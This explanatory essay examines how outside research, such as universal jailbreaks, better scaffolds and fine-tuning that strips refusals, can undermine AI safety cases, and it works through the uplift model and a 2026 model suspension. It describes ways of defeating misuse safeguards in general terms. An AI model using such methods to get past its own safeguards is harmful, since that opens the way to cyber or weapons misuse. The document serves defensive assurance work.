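# How AI developers should monitor outside research that could invalidate their safety cases

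## What a safety case is and how outside research can undermine it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written them for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and some leading AI developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have been adapting the method to AI. Before releasing a model, the developer explains why it expects no serious harm and lists the tests and assumptions behind that view. Many developers still use risk assessments, which are looser, broader judgements of a model's risks and may not spell out every step.

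A safety case's conclusion depends partly on facts outside the company's control, such as how people attack models, how much a skilled user can get out of one, and what other tools are available. Outsiders can discover something new about any of these after release, even if the model hasn't changed.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's sketch, the system's chance of causing an event with a thousand deaths must be below one in ten million per year. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access, which safeguards are running and how long the case stays valid. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

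*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out a safety case's argument in a notation of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, for instance that a model cannot help a beginner attack critical infrastructure. That claim is too vague to test, so an argument breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for a test result to support it. These steps rely on assumptions. For example, a developer might replace "the model is poor at finding software flaws" with "the model failed this set of exercises", which works only if the exercises resemble the real task.

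A defeater is a fact or doubt that, if true, breaks one of these steps. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by whether they target the claim, the evidence or the inference. In the example of the failed exercises, if someone gets the model to find serious flaws in real software, that rebuts the claim. If the testing software crashed halfway, that undermines the evidence. If the exercises are nothing like real software, the result may be accurate and still not support the claim, which undercuts the inference. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) write that searching for defeaters, like an engineer's search for hazards, is part of the job from the start.

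Outside research that casts doubt on one component of a safety case can sharply lower confidence in the whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small, seven-component fragment of a cyber safety case. It calculates that a developer must be 99.3% sure of each component to be 95% sure of the whole fragment, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If an outside paper then cut confidence in one component to 50%, confidence in the fragment would drop to roughly 48%, even if the other six stayed at 99.3%. This arithmetic assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Confidence would fall less in a case with several separate lines of support.

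### Where the method comes from

*Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the idea of a safety case to the Windscale accident of the late 1950s, the most serious nuclear power accident in British history. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases in the British nuclear industry to 1965. Elsewhere, assurance still mostly meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following rules made companies think hard about safety.

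The best-known of these accidents is Piper Alpha, an oil platform disaster that killed 167 people in July 1988. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulation should require a safety case from the operator of each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Britain adopted such regulations in 1992.

Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, despite their wide use and most practitioners' belief in them. They also note the criticism that a safety case can give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review.

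Feakins and colleagues criticise work on AI safety cases for concentrating on justifying deployment, whereas engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. This is somewhat unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who do call for updates throughout a system's life. But a developer that treats the case as a hurdle to clear before launch has little reason to reopen it afterwards.

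### "It can't" and "they can't get at it"

Two types of argument matter most for misuse. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains them with the example of a robber and a diamond. An inability argument is like arguing that the robber is an infant, who could not steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it. A control argument is like arguing that the robber is a capable adult who is in jail. In the version for misuse, called a safeguard argument, the developer argues that the model could help with something harmful but safeguards stop people from using it that way. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, banning accounts, and running classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful.

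A developer making an inability argument first has experts list the ways someone could use the model to cause harm. The experts then design safe proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real harmful tasks. In the cyber template, these are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden string.

The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to get the model to perform as well as it can. They rewrite prompts, train the model further on the task, and put it in a scaffold, software that lets it act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated attempts. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it lacks the ability.

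*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) reports that in late 2024 developers relied mainly on the argument that their models were unable to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to stop relying on this argument as models improved, and they soon began to. By May 2025, Anthropic had switched on stronger safeguards for a new model, according to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which was written partly at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

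A safeguard argument also needs a measure of how much the model matters, because people could cause harm before it existed. The usual measure is uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could already do by other means. The 2025 example expresses it as a subtraction:

uplift = risk with the safeguarded model available − risk without it

### Four ways to break the argument

The most familiar way outside research can undermine a safety case is by defeating a safeguard. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so one discovery can give users access to everything the safeguards were meant to block. Before release, developers pay for red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model or its safeguards fail. But a red team is small, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues warn that users may collectively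 put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also advises against building safety cases on the assumption, suggested by earlier research, that a jailbreak makes a model much less capable.

Outsiders can also raise the capability estimate by finding a better prompt or scaffold that lets the unchanged model do a task it failed in the developer's tests. Clymer and colleagues doubt that a red team will ever find the best scaffold for a given task. They suggest leaving a safety margin large enough that ordinary progress will not make the model dangerous. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, after which the developer must prepare a new case. The alternative is to track progress in scaffolds and withdraw the model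 if it becomes dangerous, which works only while the developer has sole control of the model's parameters.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen data, changes the model itself. Evaluators also use it for elicitation, but users can use it to produce a model that the developer never tested, with new skills or with its refusals trained away. The problem is worst for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the copies, so Goemans and colleagues think the safety case for such a model needs more foresight from the start.

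The least dramatic way for outside research to undermine a safety case is to show that a test did not measure what everyone thought it did. Psychologists worked on this problem long before AI researchers. They call it construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that reliance on multiple-choice questions will lead risk assessments to misjudge risks, but it extrapolates this from other safety properties and did not test it on dangerous knowledge. A finding that a test is flawed may affect every developer that used it, and may also show that a model is less dangerous than its score suggested.

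### When other tools catch up

Outside developments can also strengthen a safety case. Suppose that, on some scale, the risk from beginners is 2 without a model and 5 with it, so the model's uplift is 3. A year later, a free tool offers much the same help, and the risk without the model rises to 4. If the risk with the model stays at 5, its uplift has shrunk to 1. In theory, the developer could now justify weaker safeguards.

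The world in this example has still become more dangerous, which the subtraction does not show. A developer that promised to add little risk is now in a better position, but one that promised to keep total risk below a fixed level is not. Uplift falls if the new tool replaces the model's help, but it can rise if the tool makes another stage of an attack easier, because the model's help may then be more useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* lists both new jailbreaks and non-AI steps becoming easier as reasons to revise a safety case.

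### A worked example

A developer that offers a model, M, as an online service might argue in three steps that M adds little to the risk of beginners breaking into company networks. First, M cannot carry out a break-in by itself, because it solved 9 of 40 practice exercises, while a trained apprentice solves 20. Second, M could still help a person with single stages of an attack, but safeguards block that help, and red-teamers needed 80 hours on average to get past them. Third, customers can only use M as tested, because its parameters stay on the developer's servers and the developer screens any data that customers submit for fine-tuning.

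| Step | Premise | Outside finding that would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| M cannot do it alone | The exercises resemble real break-ins | A study shows that scores on such exercises do not predict success on real networks |
| M cannot do it alone | The evaluators got close to the most M can do | A new public scaffold lifts M from 9 exercises to 24 |
| Safeguards block help | Beginners have no quicker way past them than the red team had | Someone publishes a universal jailbreak that a beginner can copy in minutes |
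| Customers use M as tested | Data that pass the screening leave M's refusals and skills unchanged | Researchers remove the refusals with training data that look harmless |

The two findings are more serious in combination. The scaffold lets M carry out a whole break-in, but the safeguards still hinder a beginner who tries to use it. The jailbreak gets a beginner past those safeguards, but without the scaffold M can help only with single stages. A beginner who has both can use M for the whole break-in. A developer that assessed each paper separately and judged each tolerable would miss this.

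### Why watching users is not enough

Developers already monitor their own users by scanning requests, logging what the classifiers block, and investigating suspicious accounts. In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues also want developers to follow the wider threat landscape, review research on new attacks, and check public leaderboards of AI agents, where a better scaffold produces a higher score.

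Usage logs cannot replace monitoring of outside research. A good jailbreak gets past the classifier, so the conversation may look like ordinary traffic. Barrett and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a claim in the fragment they analysed, that incident monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day. Attackers try to stay hidden, and they sometimes exploit flaws undetected for long periods. Logs also cover only the company's own servers, so they miss downloaded copies of an open-weight model and any rival tool that has just changed the uplift calculation. A technique appears in the logs only after somebody has tried it on the company's model, whereas a paper about a competitor's model might have given weeks of warning. Logs may also never reveal that a capability test was badly designed.

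Published research also has gaps, because some people have good reasons to keep a better scaffold or jailbreak to themselves, as Goemans and colleagues concede. For those cases, a developer has to rely on its logs and on cautious thresholds.

The harder problem is deciding which findings should reopen a case. Buhl and colleagues recommend updating safety cases at regular intervals, in response to triggers, or both. A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires the developer to reassess the model. One of their examples is "a new jailbreak". Taken literally, that would reopen the case for every trick someone posts online, including those that fail against the model in question. In their conclusion, they list when and how to update a safety case after deployment as a question that still needs technical and policy research, and suggest that software and self-driving cars may offer lessons.

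Later work offers partial answers, including proposals for continuous updating. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the assumption behind each defeater and the reason for dismissing it, so that reviewers can call for a reassessment when the context changes. That helps only if someone notices the change. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe that conventional assurance documents leave out what the people responsible understand and how that understanding changes when a new defeater appears. An executive who approved a case without following its argument is unlikely to notice that a paper published six months later has invalidated a step in that argument.

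## Misuse safeguards: from red-team effort to a risk estimate

To avoid reopening its safety case for every trick posted online, a developer needs a way to tell which jailbreaks matter. The most detailed proposal is an example safety case published in 2025 by Clymer and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI safety group Redwood Research and elsewhere. They measure how long it takes someone to get past the safeguards, then convert that time into expected harm. A new jailbreak then raises the estimate of expected harm, which the developer has promised to keep below a threshold.

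The case concerns an invented developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, give real help with some kind of large-scale harm. It covers only novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and excludes skilled criminals and governments. An "attempt" is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The developer has to argue separately, from capability tests and expert judgement, that the assistant could push risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route.

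### Measuring the effort

The hypothetical developer trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers on requests and answers. It checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has learned about.

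To evaluate the safeguards, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to them. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from an assistant without safeguards, and plots how many requests each red-teamer has gotten fulfilled against the time spent. It then combines and extrapolates these curves to estimate how long it takes to get any given number of requests past the safeguards.

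Account bans would disrupt this measurement, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their scores. A separate team sets the penalty by trying to bypass the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't try.

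Much of the design is meant to make the red-teamers at least as dangerous as the novices they represent. They can take the requests in any order, whereas a real attacker would need the answers in a workable order. They may use anything a novice could obtain, including other AI models, research papers and jailbreaks sold on black markets. Contractors earn a bonus for raising the risk estimate, hold no shares in the company, and are removed if they do much worse than their colleagues. Members of the public can take part through a bounty programme that pays only for fulfilled requests.

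### Turning effort into expected harm

The uplift model needs seven inputs. Only the last one comes from attacking the safeguards.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | How the time that novices will spend on an attempt is distributed | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds if there is no assistant | Expert judgement |
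| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time to an assistant without safeguards | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red team |

Expected harm per year without the assistant is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success:

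R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages over novices who give up early and novices who persist. (The formula as printed has p_pre here, evidently a slip, since the text defines p_none for exactly this purpose.) For the safeguarded assistant, the developer uses the same formula with a different success curve, p_post:

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

uplift = R(post) − R(none)

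The red team's result enters through p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice needs time r/Q to make r requests without safeguards, and extra time E(r) to reach the same chance of success with them. So in this model, safeguards delay the assistant's answers but never make them worse.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the formulas, including that the number of attempts each year is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They admit that some of the six are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

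### A hypothetical example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that experts expect ten novices to make an attempt each year, and that each success would cause $1 billion of damage. Six of the novices will spend 4 weeks on it, three will spend 12, and one will spend 24. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, and 0.25 points with an assistant that has no safeguards. The red team finds that it takes 8 weeks to develop a jailbreak, which then works for every request. The developer has promised to keep uplift below $50 million a year.

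| Length of attempt | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance when a jailbreak costs 8 weeks | Chance when a jailbreak costs hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 12 weeks | 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 24 weeks | 1 | 2.4% | 4% | 6% |
| Expected harm per year | | $84 million | $100 million | $210 million |
| Uplift per year | | | $16 million | $126 million |

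As long as a jailbreak takes eight weeks, the four-week novices never get one. The 12-week novices could, but with only four weeks left to use it they would have a 1% chance of success, so they do better without the assistant. Only the most persistent novice benefits from the assistant, and the uplift of $16 million is well below the threshold.

The table assumes novices can ignore the assistant when it would only slow them down, but the published formula does not. Applied literally to these numbers, the formula gives an uplift of minus $14 million, which implies that a well-guarded assistant protects the public by wasting attackers' time. A careful developer wouldn't claim this as a safety benefit.

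Suppose someone publishes a method that gets a novice past the safeguards in a few hours. That delay is negligible compared with attempts that last weeks, so uplift approaches $126 million.

Uplift reaches the threshold gradually, because attempts that end soon after publication consist mostly of work done before it. Each of the nine shorter attempts gains 0.15 percentage points (0.25 minus 0.1) for each week that the method has been available. Together they raise annual uplift by 9 × 0.15% × $1 billion, or $13.5 million, each week. The persistent novice adds nothing at first, because any attempt of that length that ends in the next few weeks already has a jailbreak. Uplift has to rise by $34 million to reach the threshold, which takes about two and a half weeks. In that time the developer must notice the publication, check whether the method works on its own assistant, and either repair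 the safeguards or restrict access. If noticing and checking take a week, about ten days remain for the repair or restriction.

Clymer and colleagues ran a fuller version of this calculation. In their simulation, novices start at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so they concluded a one-month deadline to correct the deployment was short enough. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary and expect developers to move faster where they can. A month would be too long with the invented numbers above.

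If a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, or with only a few requests, the developer probably can't respond in time. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work, which is a large gap because some kinds of cyberattack may well be that fast.

### Keeping the estimate current

The hypothetical developer doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk is above the threshold. After release, the red team keeps working, sometimes on one line of attack for months, and searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks as an attacker would. In its summary of the work, the AI Security Institute calls this a continuous signal of risk.

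This approach handles outside research on jailbreaks well because nobody has to decide in advance whether a paper is important. If a published jailbreak works against this particular assistant, red-teamers will use it, their times will fall, and the uplift estimate will rise; otherwise, the estimate will stay the same.

But the red team measures only E(r). A better scaffold changes p_pre, because the same assistant can now do more for the novice. A free rival tool changes p_none. A news report that some group has taken an interest in this kind of attack might change the value of a. The developer could test its safeguards every day and miss all of these changes, so someone also has to keep the experts' inputs up to date.

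### What testers found in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic published its strongest result so far in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested new classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found one that got answers to all eight with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

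One attack, found after 30 hours, succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. A footnote in the paper describes a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. This attack arguably meets that description, so the headline finding of "no universal jailbreak" depends on using the stricter test.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is also only weak evidence that the new classifiers are much stronger, though they may well be. In about 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that answered every question. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, with about a 32% chance of producing none. This calculation is rough because it treats attempts as independent, when red-teamers actually build on their earlier work, and because Anthropic changed the questions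 and the bounty between rounds.

Another footnote, more important for a safety case, reports that an intermediate version of the classifiers also withstood 569,000 attempts in the bounty programme without anyone finding a jailbreak that got every question answered. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a stronger automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The paper reports that the attack raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from 0% to 25.5% against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to 68% with basic extra prompting. The score reflects how many specific technical details an answer contains. Finding the jailbreak took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. Against the input classifier on OpenAI's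 GPT-5, the average score was 75.6%, and the attack took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210. Both companies confirmed that they knew of no earlier attack of this kind that had worked on these systems without human help.

In April 2026, the Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). CNAS is a Washington think tank, so the figure is second-hand, and its article omits the subject of the requests, the number of testers and their level of access.

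### Why 1,736 hours and six hours are not on the same scale

The tests differ in almost every way that matters, so their results, more than 1,700 hours in January and six in April, do not establish a collapse. CNAS comes close to that reading when it writes that the February attack began a new era of easier jailbreak discovery.

The 1,736 hours are Anthropic's estimate, based on its logs, of the total time spent by all the red-teamers in a bounty programme. Most of that time went on attacks that failed. The six hours are how long an experienced government team took to succeed. A fairer comparison with the six hours is the January figure of 30 hours to find the one serious vulnerability, although that involved different people attacking a different company's model.

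The February attack probably targeted a different version of Anthropic's classifiers too. The AI Security Institute describes its target as a system on which over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced one fully successful attack, which doesn't match the January record. The institute also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it says so many blocked requests would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. But the attack needed more than three times as many queries as Anthropic's red-teamers made in the whole January test, so a test of that size could easily have missed it.

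The standards of success also differ. Anthropic required answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail, while the Institute reported average scores on questions it hadn't used to develop the attack. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of the Institute's red team complained that public findings conflict, with breaking models looking very easy on Twitter and perhaps very hard in some companies' papers.

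A successful attack is more informative than a failed one. It proves that getting past the safeguards takes no more effort than the attackers used, whereas a failure shows only that those people didn't manage it in that time. A developer estimating E(r) should therefore start from the attack that is known to work on its own system with the least effort, even if thousands of hours of other testing found nothing.

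It should also ask how much effort it takes to copy the attack. The Institute's February method took months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the Institute's help. Hardly any novice could do that. But a universal jailbreak, once found, may be a piece of text that anyone can paste, in which case a novice would only have to spend time finding it. The Institute evidently saw this danger, because it withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method.

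### The weakest inputs

Nobody knows how many novices will attempt a large-scale attack next year. In the example above, uplift crosses the threshold after two and a half weeks if there are ten attempts. With five attempts it takes almost eleven weeks, and with 20 it takes less than five days. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of four about something so rare, and that difference alone would determine whether a monthly review is adequate or far too infrequent.

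The simulation assumes that the release of a jailbreak doesn't affect how many people attempt misuse or when they start. But a well-publicised jailbreak could draw in people who would never have tried otherwise, just when the safeguards are weakest.

Clymer and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to its details. They still think an uncertain model is usually better than none. A developer can choose pessimistic inputs, they say, but inputs that are too pessimistic will cause false alarms and burden the developer needlessly. This is a fair defence of using the model to compare situations, such as before and after a jailbreak, but a weaker defence of relying on the exact deadline it produces. A developer would do better to calculate the deadline for a wide range of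 inputs and plan for the shorter results.

Red-teamers are imperfect stand-ins for criminals even when they are more skilled. Clymer and colleagues ask only that red-teamers be more competent on average than individual novices, but novices can also copy jailbreaks that the far larger number of ordinary users post after release. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the red team keep working for as long as the assistant is available and use whatever the public discovers. This covers published jailbreaks but not searches that the red team never thought to make, as happened when outside experts broke the classifiers that had survived Anthropic's bounty programme.

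The simulation does make one conservative assumption, which is that a jailbroken assistant is as capable as one without safeguards. Jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on their older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. They find this only slightly reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less. Zhu and colleagues similarly warned against relying on such losses.

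Unpublished attacks are the hardest to deal with. The hypothetical developer would buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price fell to what a novice might conceivably pay. Jailbreaks that cost more than that wouldn't help novices, and the developer could buy the rest. This reasoning fails if a seller refuses to deal with the developer, or if a private group shares its method for free.

The safety case allows some time for an attack to stay hidden. In the simulation, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. As the claim is worded, the developer's one month begins only when it identifies the growing risk, which leaves two months to identify it. If an attack circulates privately for longer than that, the developer can meet its own deadline and still exceed the threshold.

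### How quickly a developer can repair its safeguards

If retraining every 24 hours works, the developer can comfortably meet most of these deadlines, and each jailbreak becomes less useful. In the example safety case, experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three fulfilled requests a day. So a jailbreak that lasts one day yields at most three useful answers before the novice has to find another.

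During testing, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could run through the entire set of requests before the next daily update, which no novice would have reason to do. The developer therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. When jailbreaks are too rare to give a reliable measurement, the developer edits existing ones to create variants, gives these to different red-teamers, and measures how much use they get from the variants before retraining blocks them.

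The 24-hour figure comes from a hypothetical company, but real classifiers can support a similar process. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's earlier system, for which the company generates training examples from a written description of what the model may and may not discuss. When a new threat appears, the company can revise the description and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks to accumulate.

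Adding new jailbreaks to a classifier's training data can't fix every weakness. When Cunningham and colleagues found two classes of attack that got past the earlier system, they changed its design so that one classifier reads the request and the answer together instead of judging each separately. The papers on the two systems are a year apart, which doesn't tell us how long the repair took, but redesigning a classifier is clearly a bigger job than adding training examples.

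A repair also needs testing. Anthropic's red-teamers made 226,000 attempts on the first redesigned version and 569,000 on the next. A developer can retrain a classifier overnight, but it takes longer to find out whether the new one is as strong as the old one against other attacks. The developer also has to check that the fix doesn't block too many legitimate users. Anthropic had reduced refusals of ordinary traffic from 0.38% in the earlier system to 0.05% by January 2026, and a hurried fix could easily undo that.

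The AI Security Institute doubts that better classifiers alone can stop its February attack, because the attack is a general procedure that can produce new jailbreaks when a developer blocks the old ones. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, as well as judging each one separately. It told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack before publishing, and both companies developed specific defences. Such advance notice is about the best a developer can hope for, since it can begin repairs before the deadline starts running, but it depends entirely on the discoverer choosing to tell the company first.

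### Holding back new models

A developer that can't repair its safeguards fast enough can restrict access to the model or not release it. On 30 November 2026, five months after a reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's CNN report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

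Separately, Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

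The pause can be consistent with the company having reported its most robust classifiers ten months earlier, because safeguards have to improve as models do to keep the risk constant. Suppose that the developer in the hypothetical example builds a new model that is twice as helpful to novices, so that each week of unrestricted use adds 0.5 percentage points to their chance of success. The safeguards are as good as before, and a jailbreak still takes eight weeks. Under the uplift model, uplift rises from $16 million to $80 million a year, well over the threshold, even though no one has discovered a new attack.

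A pause on new releases does nothing about models already in use. If someone publishes a jailbreak for one of them, the developer still has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before uplift crosses the threshold.

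## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic had to reassess a model already in public use while the US government was demanding its withdrawal. The company released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By Friday night it was offline worldwide, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards and the Commerce Department had responded with export controls. Anthropic concluded that its safety argument still held despite the finding. The government was not persuaded, and the model stayed offline until 1 July.

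### What Anthropic disclosed at launch

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went through a programme called Project Glasswing to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 went to the general public. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

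Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Because the classifiers fired consistently on all its tests of cyber capability, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave users no uplift over Opus 4.8. This argument relies on safeguards rather than on the model's inability to carry out attacks.

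Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but did not present them as unbreakable. Its automated red-teamer got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under that model's usual safeguards. A public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. However, participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they could neither automate their attacks heavily nor rewind a conversation after a block. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox behind those similar safeguards, although it needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version.

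The UK's AI Security Institute tested the final safeguards and within a few hours found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, its red-teamers could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. They were still trying to get it to finish long tasks reliably when Fable 5 launched. The Institute warned that these times did not measure how the safeguards' robustness compared with that of other models' safeguards, because it had spent much of the period adapting its methods. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said of these results only that the Institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak.

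Close readers of the system card therefore knew on 9 June that skilled people could get some offensive help from Fable 5. Anthropic had allowed for findings such as another narrow jailbreak, but not for an easy technique that gave access to Mythos-level skills. The dispute that followed was largely about which of these Amazon had found.

### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its own researchers had found. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the findings with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model.

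At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

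Accounts of that Friday conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those who worked for Anthropic, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone's access to both models by about 10 p.m.

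Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### Rerunning the tasks on weaker models

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described a demonstration that had found a few minor software flaws, all previously known. Anthropic said other public models could find them without any bypass. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the first statement.

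Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

This method applies the idea of uplift to a single jailbreak. Help that users can also get from GPT-5.5 adds nothing to the risk. The method requires few resources, and any developer can use it on a report that includes reproducible tasks.

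But the tasks were too easy to support the whole conclusion. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report, told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only known flaws and ones they had planted themselves (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). Success at a task that Haiku 4.5 can also do doesn't show whether a model is weak or very strong, so it leaves open what Fable 5 would do if someone used the same technique on a harder task.

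A more informative experiment would use the technique on work that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 mostly can't, such as the Firefox test. The safeguards would still be effective if Fable 5 produced working attacks in about 9% of trials, but nearly useless against this technique if the rate were close to 88%. Anthropic may well have tried something similar during its two weeks of work with the government, but the only comparison it published is the one on Amazon's tasks.

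### The safety margin

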